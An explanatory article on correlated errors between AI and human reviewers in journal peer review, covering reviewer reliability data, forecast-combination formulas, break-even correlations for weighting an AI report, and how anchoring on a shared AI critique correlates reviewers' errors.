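# Correlated errors between AI and human reviewers in journal peer review

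## How journals combine reviewers' judgments, and where errors come from

In peer review, scholarly journals ask outside experts to assess a manuscript before an editor decides whether to publish it. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now write these assessments too, and some journals and conferences have begun to use an AI review alongside the human ones. The quality of AI reviews has risen quickly. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) had an AI model and former journal editors judge reviews blind, and both preferred the AI's reviews to those of well-paid human experts. However, the study compared individual reviews and did not measure the collective effects of switching to AI reviewing. Even an excellent extra reviewer adds little to a panel if it misjudges the same papers as the other reviewers,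 so a journal's gain depends heavily on how much the errors of AI and human reviewers overlap.

### From reports to a decision

*Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* (Skipper, 2021) describes the usual process at *Nature* and its sister journals. In-house editors read each manuscript and reject it if the evidence does not support its claims. They send the rest to two or three reviewers, or more for multidisciplinary work, chosen so that together they can judge all the methods and the conclusions. The editors then weigh the reviewers' arguments against the authors' replies, often over several rounds, and decide. Under the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, a journal does not have to follow reviewers' recommendations, whether favorable or negative, and the editor is responsible for the decision.

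Reviewers' recommendations strongly influence editors' decisions, and negative ones seem to count for more. Welch writes in *Does your paper or the draw of the referee matter more?* that one unfavourable view is usually enough to eliminate a paper. Schultz's study of 500 manuscripts submitted to *Monthly Weather Review*, summarised in EASE's *Number of reviewers and editors’ rejection rate* (2010), similarly found that editors were likely to reject a manuscript when any reviewer recommended rejection. If one such recommendation always led to rejection, adding reviewers would increase the chance of rejecting a sound paper. For example, if each reviewer has a 20% chance of wrongly recommending rejection, and these mistakes are independent, a sound paper would be rejected 36% of the time with two reviewers and 49% of the time with three. Schultz found no significant difference in rejection rates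 between two reviewers and three, which suggests that editors do not apply the rule mechanically.

The simplest model of an editor who weighs all the reports is an unweighted average of the reviewers' scores. It leaves out the reviewers' arguments, which may matter more than the scores, but it makes the value of a second opinion easy to calculate.

### Why a second opinion helps

Suppose every paper has a true quality on a ten-point scale, which nobody observes directly. A reviewer's *error* is the difference between their estimate and the true quality. The *variance* of the errors is their average squared distance from their mean, which measures how spread out they are. *Error correlation* measures how closely two reviewers' errors on the same papers move together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (an identical pattern). A *bias* is a tendency to err in one direction, on all papers or on papers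 of a certain kind.

The invented numbers below give the errors of two reviewers, A and B, on four papers. In the lower half, both reviewers also take two points off papers 2 and 3, because the authors write English as a foreign language.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 | Mean error | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Reviewer B | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
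| Average of A and B | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| A with language penalty | +2 | −4 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 5 |
| B with language penalty | +2 | 0 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 5 |
| Average with language penalty | +2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 3 |

In the upper half, the error correlation is 0. The reviewers err in the same direction on papers 1 and 4 and in opposite directions on papers 2 and 3, where their errors cancel. The variance of the average is half that of either reviewer. If B had made exactly the same errors as A, the correlation would have been 1 and the average would have equalled A's score on every paper, so the editor would have learned nothing from B.

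With the language penalty, the reviewers' private errors on papers 2 and 3 still cancel, but averaging does not recover the two lost points. The error correlation rises to 0.2, because one of each reviewer's five units of variance now comes from a common source. Adding reviewers with the same habit and independent private errors would shrink the private part towards zero, but would not change the common unit or the mean error of −1. A penalty that fell equally on all papers would do less damage, because the ranking would not change and the editor could lower the bar.

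Reviewers do have habits of this kind. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues) cites an experiment in which identical scientific content received lower ratings when its English read as non-native. *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?* (Card, DellaVigna and colleagues, 2019) found that papers by women in economics journals drew about 25% more citations than comparable papers by men, which suggests that they had faced a higher bar. Editors largely followed the referees, so women's papers were 6 percentage points less likely to be invited for revision than their citations would have justified. Citations are a disputable measure of quality, but the mechanism is the one shown in the table, where a second referee with the same tendency does not correct the first.

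### How noisy human review is

A large part of reviewers' errors is not shared between them. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean reliability of 0.34. About a third of the variation in ratings therefore reflected something about the manuscript on which reviewers agreed, and the rest depended on who reviewed it. Giving larger studies more weight lowered the figure to 0.23. In studies that reported agreement as Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the mean was 0.17. These figures may still overstate agreement, since larger studies found less of it, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies are published mainly when they show reviewers agreeing. *Referee Recommendations* (Welch, 2014) found a similar balance at eight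 economics and finance journals, where the part of a recommendation specific to the referee was about twice as important as the part that referees had in common.

Some of this disagreement arises because certain reviewers mark everyone down, but more of it concerns the particular paper. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied grant applications at four Norwegian funders and traced only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to stable tendencies of individual reviewers. One reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, while the average score of a typical panel of three to five members reached 0.50 to 0.65. The funder with the lowest figure would need 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. Reliability here means only that another panel would give a similar score, so a prejudice common to all reviewers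 would raise it.

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice measured how such noise affects decisions. In 2014 and 2021, they sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees and compared their decisions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analyse the 2014 experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

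| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation of the committees' average final scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

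About half of the accepted papers, then, were accepted because of which committee reviewed them. Many of these were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted borderline verdicts as agreement, disagreement in 2021 fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. The committees agreed even less on which papers were best. One chose 29 for oral or spotlight presentation and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. A journal that takes a paper through several rounds of revision may do better than a conference with a fixed deadline, so the figure of one half does not apply directly to journals. But the low reliability that Bornmann and colleagues found comes largely from journals.

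Cortes and Lawrence also modeled each 2014 score as the sum of a component common to all reviewers of the paper, an offset for the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The fitted variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. Once they had removed the offset, about half of the remaining variance came from opinion that no other reviewer shared. The model predicts that the average scores of two committees, each with three independent reviewers, should correlate at about 0.75, but the observed correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that committee members influence one another when they discuss a paper, so some of their agreement is shared error.

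*Score correlation*, the extent to which two reviewers' scores move together, reflects both agreement about true quality and shared error. Cortes and Lawrence call the component that reviewers' scores share "objective quality", but Welch allows that referees may be agreeing on true quality or on writing style. Cortes and Lawrence also write that "consistency does not imply correctness". For example, two committees that accepted papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly and choose badly. A high score correlation between an AI and a human reviewer could likewise come from agreement about true quality or from shared error.

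### Two ways for an AI reviewer to lose its independence

An AI reviewer may have the same tendencies as human reviewers before either sees the other's report (*shared bias*). Language models learn from human writing, and one known worry that King and Worthington list is that this teaches the models to prefer authors with famous names or institutions. A model with that preference would repeat the human error even if it never saw a human reviewer's report.

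The other way is through the reviewers. People who read an assessment before forming their own tend to move towards it, which is called *anchoring*. If several reviewers read the same AI report, its mistakes enter all of their reports, and errors that were independent become correlated. This added correlation is called *induced correlation*. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* describes reviewers in this situation as replicating each other's mistakes and sharing the same blind spots.

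For Paper 2 in the upper half of the table, Reviewer A's score was 2 points too low and Reviewer B's was 2 points too high. If an AI report overrates the paper by 4 points, the reviewers never see it, and the editor averages all three scores, the panel's error is (−2 + 2 + 4) / 3, or about 1.3 points. If each reviewer first moves halfway towards the AI's score, their errors become +1 and +3, and the panel's error doubles to about 2.7 points. The editor now sees three favourable reports instead of a split, and has less reason to look again. When the AI's score is right, the same movement brings both reviewers' scores closer to the correct one. Whether reading the report helps or harms overall therefore depends on how accurate the AI is and how far reviewers move.

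Anchoring and shared bias need different remedies. Hiding the AI report until reviewers have submitted their own prevents anchoring on it, whatever the quality of the model, but doesn't remove a bias that the reviewers and the AI already shared. To reduce the effect of shared bias, a journal needs an AI whose errors differ from the reviewers', perhaps through another model, other instructions, or a narrower task such as checking the statistics. It could also correct for the bias if it knew its size. Adding more AI reviewers may not help much. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature*-family journals and found an overlap of 21% between pairs of AI reviewers, against 3% between pairs of humans. Overlapping criticisms may all be correct, so this is not a measure of error correlation, but it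 suggests that a second AI reviewer adds fewer new criticisms than a second human does.

### How AI reviews enter the process today

AI enters peer review most visibly as a separate report that the editor receives alongside the human ones. The AAAI-26 conference added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. If human reviewers submit their reports before they can see the AI's, their errors stay as independent as they were, and the main concern is shared bias. Showing reviewers the AI report while they work may help them find problems they would have missed, but it also carries the highest risk of anchoring.

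In a third use of AI, a human drafts the review and the AI comments on it. At ICLR, another machine-learning conference, organisers offered AI feedback on randomly selected reviews, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that blinded raters judged the revised reviews better and longer. Reviewers have already formed a view of the paper when they receive the feedback, which should limit anchoring, but feedback on their verdict could still change it.

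The remaining route is undisclosed use, in which reviewers consult AI tools without the journal's knowledge. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a proposal published in *Management Science*, calls this "shadow AI". The ICMJE rules require reviewers to ask permission before using AI, but private use appears to be common. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) describes a survey by the publisher Frontiers in which more than half of about 1,600 researchers had used AI for peer review. The share was 77% in China and 31% in North America. The survey does not separate permitted from hidden use. Detection software gives lower figures. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) lists an estimate that AI generated about 20% of reviews at ICLR and 12% at *Nature Communications* in 2025, up from almost none before 2022. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer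 Reviews* (2026) cautions that such counts probably miss many human-written reviews that were polished with AI.

Banning AI may not make reviewers' judgments independent again. *The Rise of AI-Generated Peer Reviews*, in RST Journal, reports that detectable signs of AI in oncology journals' reviews fell after formal bans and then rose again. If two reviewers consult the same chatbot without disclosing it, their reports appear independent, and the editor cannot tell whether any agreement between them comes from the manuscript or the chatbot.

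## What an added review is worth when its errors overlap with the others

The simplest case to analyse is one without anchoring, where human reviewers submit their reports without seeing the AI's and the editor alone combines them. The value of the AI report then depends on its accuracy, how much its errors overlap with the reviewers', and how much weight the editor gives it. Economists and statisticians worked out most of the mathematics decades ago, while studying how best to combine forecasts.

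### How many independent reviewers a panel is worth

Bates and Granger (1969) showed that the average of two forecasts can be more accurate than either one. In an example that *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces, the errors of two forecasts had variances of 196 and 188, and the errors of their average had a variance of 150. If the errors had been independent, the variance of the average would have been 96. The figure of 150 implies an error correlation of about 0.56. Even with that much overlap, the average had an error variance a fifth lower than that of the better forecast.

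In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, Winkler (1981) allowed for such overlap when combining experts' opinions and found that the result was quite sensitive to it. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, quote his reasons for the overlap: experts often have similar training, see the same data and use similar aids. All of these could apply to an AI reviewer, which reads the same manuscript as the human reviewers and has learned from much of the same literature.

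Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, expressed the cost of overlap as a number of independent experts. Suppose that *k* reviewers each have error variance V, and that the errors of every pair have correlation *c*. The variance of their average is then

V × [1 + (k − 1)c] / k

A panel of *n* independent reviewers would have a variance of V/n. Setting the two equal gives the equivalent number of independent reviewers:

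n = k / [1 + (k − 1)c]

As the panel grows, *n* approaches 1/c but never passes it.

| Reviewers | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Ceiling | none | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a fourth reviewer adds the equivalent of about a quarter of an independent one. Clemen and Winkler describe the ceilings as remarkably low, and Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, say that one more correlated expert is usually worth very little. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) reports the same pattern among professional forecasters. Each added forecaster made the average more accurate, but the gains shrank sharply, and the dependence between the forecasters' errors helped explain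 how fast.

Adding more models to an all-AI panel soon stops helping much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. *RoPoLL* (2026) puts the limit for a pool of 13 AI judges at about 2.0 independent judges on two benchmarks and 1.4 on a third. Neither study involved manuscripts, and the models Kohli tested are no longer the strongest. Still, a journal that plans to use several AI reviewers should not assume that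 each adds as much as an independent reviewer would.

Another opinion adds more among human peer reviewers than among most experts, because reviewers' scores are less correlated. Broomell and Budescu list correlations between experts' judgments of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling, while Bornmann and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.34 between journal reviewers' scores. If reviewers' errors are unrelated to true quality, the correlation between their errors cannot exceed the correlation between their scores. The error correlation is then at most about 0.34, and the ceiling on what a group of human reviewers can be worth is at least about three independent reviewers.

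Hogarth (1978) asked which experts to add to a group. His formula, which Broomell and Budescu show to be essentially equivalent to Clemen and Winkler's, favours experts who lower the group's average correlation over those who are individually most accurate. A journal choosing between two AI models may therefore do better to add the one that scores lower on a benchmark of review quality, if its errors overlap less with those of the other reviewers.

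### The break-even correlation

An AI report is not quite like one more human report. The AI may be more or less accurate than a reviewer, and its errors may overlap with the reviewers' errors more than theirs overlap with one another. The calculation therefore needs separate symbols:

- m is the number of human reviewers, and V is the error variance of each;
- B is the error variance of the human reviewers' average score, which is V/m if they are independent;
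- A is the error variance of the AI;
- q is the error correlation between the AI and one human reviewer.

The *covariance* of two errors is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The AI's error has covariance C = q√(AV) with each reviewer's error, and therefore also with the error of the reviewers' average.

If the editor gives the AI's score a weight of *x* and the human average the remaining 1 − x, the error variance of the combined score is

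x²A + (1 − x)²B + 2x(1 − x)C

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, use this formula, which goes back to Bates and Granger. The variance is lowest when

x = (B − C) / (A + B − 2C)

and this ideal weight reduces the variance from B by (B − C)² / (A + B − 2C).

Both expressions are zero when C = B. To see why, imagine moving 1% of the weight from the panel to the AI. The panel's own contribution to the variance falls by about 2% of B, but the overlap adds about 2% of C. The AI's own noise hardly matters at so small a weight, because the formula multiplies A by x². If C is smaller than B, some positive weight on the AI improves the score. If C equals B, none does. Since C = q√(AV), the break-even correlation is

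q = B / √(AV)

Beyond the break-even point, the ideal weight is negative. The AI's errors then follow the panel's so closely, and are so much larger, that a very high AI score is mainly a sign that the panel has also scored the paper too high. An ideal editor would correct for this by subtracting part of the AI's score. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, note that negative weights can push the combined figure outside the range of the individual ones, which some decision makers might consider unreasonable. No journal marks a paper down because a report praised it, so the best realistic choice is to ignore the AI's score.

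For example, if three independent reviewers and an AI each have an error variance of 1, then V = A = 1, B = 1/3 and C = q. With ideal weights, the break-even correlation is 1/3.

An editor is more likely to count the AI as a fourth equal vote. The variance of the four-vote average is (9B + A + 6C)/16, which here is (4 + 6q)/16. This equals the original panel's variance of 1/3 when q is 2/9, about 0.22.

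| Error correlation q | Ideal weight on the AI | Error variance with ideal weight | Error variance with equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 20.6% | 0.285 | 0.288 |
| 0.2 | 14.3% | 0.314 | 0.325 |
| 0.22 | 12.5% | 0.319 | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | 4.5% | 0.332 | 0.363 |
| 0.33 | 0% | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 | −12.5% | 0.325 | 0.400 |

Most of the benefit disappears well before the correlation reaches the break-even point. At a correlation of 0.2, even ideal weighting gives less than a quarter of the improvement from an independent AI. Between 0.22 and 0.33, the AI review can still improve the score if it gets less weight than the human reviews, but an editor who weights all four equally gets a less accurate score than the three reviewers would have produced alone.

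### Why no single threshold fits every journal

The thresholds of 0.33 and 0.22 apply only to one panel and one AI. With equal votes, the AI's general break-even point is C = [(2m + 1)B − A] / (2m). The table applies both formulas to other cases.

| Human reviewers | Error correlation between them | AI's error variance, relative to one reviewer's | Break-even q, ideal weight | Break-even q, equal votes |
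|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.19 | below 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

A noisier AI lowers both thresholds, but the one for equal votes falls much faster. With three independent reviewers, adding an AI with more than 7/3 of a reviewer's error variance as an equal fourth vote makes the average less accurate, even if the AI's errors are independent of theirs. Larger panels also have lower thresholds because they have less error left to remove. Correlation between the human reviewers raises both thresholds, because it makes their average less accurate and an outside view more useful.

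If the AI is more accurate than the whole panel's average, so that A is smaller than B, C can never reach B and the ideal weight on the AI is always positive. By the same reasoning, the human reviewers then add nothing to the AI when C = A. King and Worthington found that judges preferred AI reviews, but that does not show that any journal is in this position, because a better report may not have a proportionately smaller error in its score.

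How likely an AI is to cross the ideal break-even point without seeing the human reports depends on the tendencies that reviewers have in common. The AI cannot know the private errors of the particular reviewers an editor invites, so over many papers its errors can follow theirs only through these shared tendencies. If reviewers had none, q would be 0, so assuming three fully independent reviewers simplifies the arithmetic but is unrealistic when errors overlap.

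The language penalty from the first section, which took two points off half of the papers, gives a more realistic one. With three reviewers who share it, the average score has an error variance of 2.33. Now add, as a fourth equal vote, an AI whose private errors are as large as a reviewer's:

- With no language penalty, the AI lowers the variance to 1.56.
- With the same two-point penalty as the reviewers, it lowers the variance to 2.00.
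- With a four-point penalty, it raises the variance to 2.56.

An AI review adds nothing when its penalty reaches about 3.2 points under equal voting, or about 4.7 under ideal weighting. An AI that shares the reviewers' prejudice to the same degree is thus less useful than an unprejudiced one, but still worth adding if it isn't too noisy. It would have to exaggerate the prejudice considerably to be useless even to an ideal editor.

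Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion by modelling a person and an AI who each hold some of the available evidence. They measure overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, which is C/B in the notation used here. This share cannot exceed 1, so in their model the AI can become worthless but never deserves a negative weight. They also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI models improve, if newer models take in more evidence of the same kinds. Upgrading the AI would then reduce its noise without making its errors any more distinct from the person's. Access to evidence that reviewers rarely examine, such as the raw data behind a paper, could reduce the overlap.

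### Choosing a weight without knowing the correlation

A journal has to estimate A, B and C to find the ideal weight, and Claeskens and colleagues show why errors in that estimate can cancel the benefit of weighting. When the weight is estimated from separate data, these errors increase the combined variance by the variance of the weight estimate times A + B − 2C. Compared with ignoring the AI, ideal weighting reduces the variance by the square of the ideal weight times the same quantity. An estimated weight therefore does worse, on average, than ignoring the AI whenever its standard error is larger than the ideal weight. In the example with three independent reviewers and q = 0.2, the ideal weight is 14.3%. The estimated weight would do worse than equal votes if its standard error were above 10.7 percentage points, and worse than ignoring the AI if it were above 14.3.

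Clemen and Winkler combined four econometric models' forecasts of US economic output. They estimated weights from the previous 20 quarters, taking full account of correlations, and compared the results with a simple average. The simple average had the lower mean squared error in seven of eight comparisons. For nominal output one quarter ahead, its error was 18.2, compared with 25.3 for the estimated weights. The forecasts' errors were highly correlated, so small changes in the estimated correlations caused large changes in the weights. When Clemen and Winkler ignored the correlations and weighted the forecasts only by accuracy, the error was 18.4, almost as low as the simple average's.

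Ignoring correlation can do more harm than this. Amin and colleagues analyse people who treat an AI's opinion as independent when it is not, which psychologists call *correlation neglect*. If overlap (C/B) is below one half, these people gain from any AI, however weak, provided they judge its accuracy correctly. Above one half, a weak AI makes them less accurate because they count the shared evidence twice and learn little new. Only a sufficiently accurate AI makes up for the double counting. An editor makes this mistake by giving an equal vote to an AI that is as noisy as one reviewer if their errors overlap, which is why the two thresholds in the example differ.

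A journal that suspects overlap but cannot measure it could give the AI half a vote. In the same example, this raises the break-even correlation from 0.22 to 0.28. If the AI's errors turn out to be independent, using half a vote instead of a full one increases the error variance only slightly, from 0.250 to 0.265.

### From error variance to wrong decisions

Journals care about variance mainly because it leads them to accept or reject the wrong papers. Consider a journal that accepts half of its submissions. A decision is wrong if the paper's true quality is in the upper half and its combined score in the lower half, or the reverse. Let *s* be the error variance of the combined score divided by the variance of true quality across submissions. If both errors and true quality follow normal distributions, the correlation between score and true quality is 1/√(1 + s), and the share of wrong decisions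 is

arccos(1/√(1 + s)) / π

with the angle in radians. Perfect scores (s = 0) give no wrong decisions, and worthless ones approach 50%. Hogarth's formula predicts the same correlation between a panel's average and the truth, so his approach and the one based on variances lead to the same error rate.

Calculating the value of an added review requires an estimate of how noisy a reviewer is. Bornmann and colleagues found a reliability of 0.34. If that came entirely from agreement about true quality, the variance of one reviewer's errors would be about twice the variance of true quality. In the table, the ratio is exactly 2, the human reviewers' errors are independent of each other, and the AI is as noisy as one human reviewer and has an equal vote.

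| Panel | s | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 2.000 | 30.4% |
| Three reviewers | 0.667 | 21.8% |
| Three reviewers and AI, q = 0 | 0.500 | 19.6% |
| Three reviewers and AI, q = 0.1 | 0.575 | 20.7% |
| Three reviewers and AI, q = 0.2 | 0.650 | 21.6% |
| Three reviewers and AI, q = 0.3 | 0.725 | 22.5% |
| Three reviewers and AI, q = 0.4 | 0.800 | 23.2% |

Among 1,000 submissions, adding an independent AI reviewer would prevent about 22 wrong decisions, while adding one with an error correlation of 0.4 would cause about 14. Both effects are small compared with the 86 wrong decisions that the journal avoids by using three reviewers instead of one. The independent AI reduces variance by a quarter but wrong decisions by only a tenth, partly because many wrong decisions concern papers near the cut-off, where an extra review changes little. With three reviewers, a paper one standard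 deviation above the cut-off has an 11% chance of rejection, which an independent AI reduces to 8%. For a paper only a tenth of a standard deviation above the cut-off, the chance falls from 45% to 44%.

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) find that a more capable AI can make a person who neglects correlation less accurate on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a paper's central claim is correct. Suppose an editor who relies on the human reports would be right 76.0% of the time, and an AI has a fifth as much evidence as the editor, who already knows nine-tenths of it. By their formula, if the editor treats the AI's view as independent, accuracy falls to 75.2%. The same mistake with an AI that had as much evidence as the editor, and the same share of overlap, would raise accuracy to 76.6%. Both effects are again small.

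The calculation for a journal that accepts half its papers does not apply directly to more selective journals. If scores were no better than chance, a journal that accepted a quarter of its submissions would get 37.5% of its decisions wrong, compared with 50% at a journal that accepted half. But three-quarters of the papers it published would be ones it should have rejected.

Assuming that errors are normally distributed is also a simplification. Reviewers usually score on a coarse scale, and a reviewer who misses a fatal flaw may be wrong by far more than a normal distribution would predict. In such cases, averaging also undervalues a good report. If only the AI notices that a proof fails at a particular step, the editor can check that step and reject the paper, however strongly the AI's errors correlate with the other reviewers' errors on other papers. The break-even point applies to the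 AI's score or overall verdict, which the editor cannot check this way.

### What averaging leaves in place

The formulas also assume that errors average out to zero. A constant bias violates this assumption, but it is the easiest violation to handle. In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026) had three AI models and 14 human reviewers rate 160 conference abstracts from 1 to 5. The human reviewers did not see the AI scores. On average, ChatGPT-5 scored 0.24 points above the human reviewers, Gemini-3-Pro 0.42 above and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.02 below. The comparison does not show whether the AI was too lenient or the humans too strict. If Gemini's score were one of four weighted equally, it would raise the combined score by about 0.1 points. An editor could offset this by raising the acceptance threshold if every paper had an AI review.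 If only some papers had one, those papers would have an unfair advantage.

A bias against one group of papers is harder to remove. Suppose reviewers take half a standard deviation of true quality off papers from little-known institutions, and these papers are too few to move the cut-off. A paper from such an institution that is truly 0.3 standard deviations above the cut-off will then appear, on average, 0.2 below it. With the three reviewers from the last table, it has a 60% chance of rejection. Adding a fourth reviewer with independent private errors but the same prejudice raises the chance to 61%, and a total of ten such reviewers raises it to 67%. As more are added, rejection becomes almost certain, because averaging removes the random errors that sometimes lifted the paper above the cut-off. If the fourth reviewer were instead an AI with an equal vote, as noisy as one reviewer but without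 the prejudice, the chance would fall to 54%, because the average penalty would be a quarter smaller.

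## What happens when every reviewer reads the same AI report

So far, only the editor has combined the AI's judgment with the human ones. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Hemant Bhargava and seven colleagues propose that journals instead show the AI report to reviewers while they work. The journal's own AI would write a structured critique of each new submission, without recommending acceptance or rejection. The paper's authors could reply in writing but not yet change the manuscript, and the reviewers would then receive the manuscript, the critique and the reply. Bhargava and colleagues also modeled mathematically how this affects the panel's accuracy.

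### How the model works

Each reviewer first forms an estimate of the paper's quality, with error variance V. The AI's estimate has error variance A. The reviewer's final score is a weighted average of the two:

final score = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

The *reliance weight*, w, is 0 for a reviewer who ignores the AI and approaches 1 for a reviewer who copies it. If a reviewer would have given a paper 5, the AI gave it 9 and w is 0.25, the reviewer's final score is 6. Bhargava and colleagues present this as an abstraction, not a description of how reviewers think.

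The editor averages the final scores of m reviewers. Every score contains the same AI error, multiplied by w, and averaging cannot remove it. The reviewers' own errors, multiplied by 1 − w, partly cancel. If all the errors are independent and average out to zero over many papers, the error variance of the panel's average is

w²A + (1 − w)²B

where B = V/m is the error variance of the same panel without the AI. The first term is a floor, because extra reviewers shrink only the second. For example, if w is 0.5 and the AI is as noisy as one reviewer, the floor is a quarter of V. No panel of this kind, however large, can then be more accurate than four reviewers who never saw the AI report.

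The AI's error also makes the reviewers' errors move together. The induced correlation between any two of them is the AI's share of the error variance in one final score:

w²A / [w²A + (1 − w)²V]

The table shows the results for three reviewers when A = V = 1. The last column uses the previous section's formula and assumptions for wrong decisions.

| Reliance weight | Variance from the AI | Variance from the reviewers | Panel's error variance | Induced correlation | Wrong decisions |
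|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 21.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.270 | 0.280 | 0.01 | 20.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.062 | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.10 | 19.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.280 | 0.31 | 20.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.50 | 21.8% |
| 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.021 | 0.583 | 0.90 | 26.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 30.4% |

Some reliance on the AI report is useful, since at a weight of 0.25, three reviewers who read it are as accurate as four independent reviewers. The editor could get the same accuracy by hiding the report from the reviewers and giving the AI a quarter of the total weight, because the variance formula is the same. Keeping the report separate also lets the editor choose the AI's weight. When reviewers read the report, w depends on their habits, and the editor cannot determine it from their final scores.

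An editor who shows reviewers the AI report and then averages it in as a fourth vote counts it twice. If the reviewers' reliance weight is 0.25, the AI's total weight becomes 0.44 and the error variance rises from 0.250 to 0.297. If their reliance weight is one third, the AI's total weight becomes 0.5 and the AI report no longer reduces the error variance.

Reading the same AI report can correlate reviewers' errors without making the panel less accurate. At a weight of 0.5, the error variance of each reviewer's score falls from 1 to 0.5, while the correlation rises from 0 to 0.5. The two effects cancel exactly, so the panel is as accurate as it was without the AI. But it looks more reliable to the editor, because the gap between any two reviewers' scores shrinks by the factor 1 − w, here to half its usual size, whether the AI is right or wrong.

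### Why one shared mistake costs more than several separate ones

If each reviewer consulted a different AI, and these AIs made independent errors, the first term of the formula would be w²A/m instead of w²A. With three reviewers who still give the AI a weight of 0.5, the panel's error variance would be 0.167, half what it is with a shared report.

*Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in an experiment with 600 people. Groups of four estimated a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Everyone saw an accurate thermometer, though they were told it might be noisy. From the second round, they also saw the other members' previous estimates. In some groups, the software altered these estimates separately for each recipient. In others, it altered an estimate before storing it, so several members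 could see the same wrong number. The alterations were the same size in both conditions, up to 5 units on a scale from 50 to 250.

Groups with stored errors spent more rounds clustered tightly around a wrong value. Their members did not follow one another more strongly than members of other groups did, but the influence did more damage because it acted on errors they had in common. Journal reviewers usually work alone, without 25 rounds of mutual influence, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the experiment supports the model's central mechanism.

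Giving each reviewer a report from a different model would only partly solve the problem. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), a theoretical analysis of AI credibility labels on online content, finds that independent signals for each user raise the limit on what a group can learn, but AI models are far from independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions and found a mean error correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, giving three reviewers three different models instead of the same one would reduce the AI's contribution to the panel's variance by only 15%.

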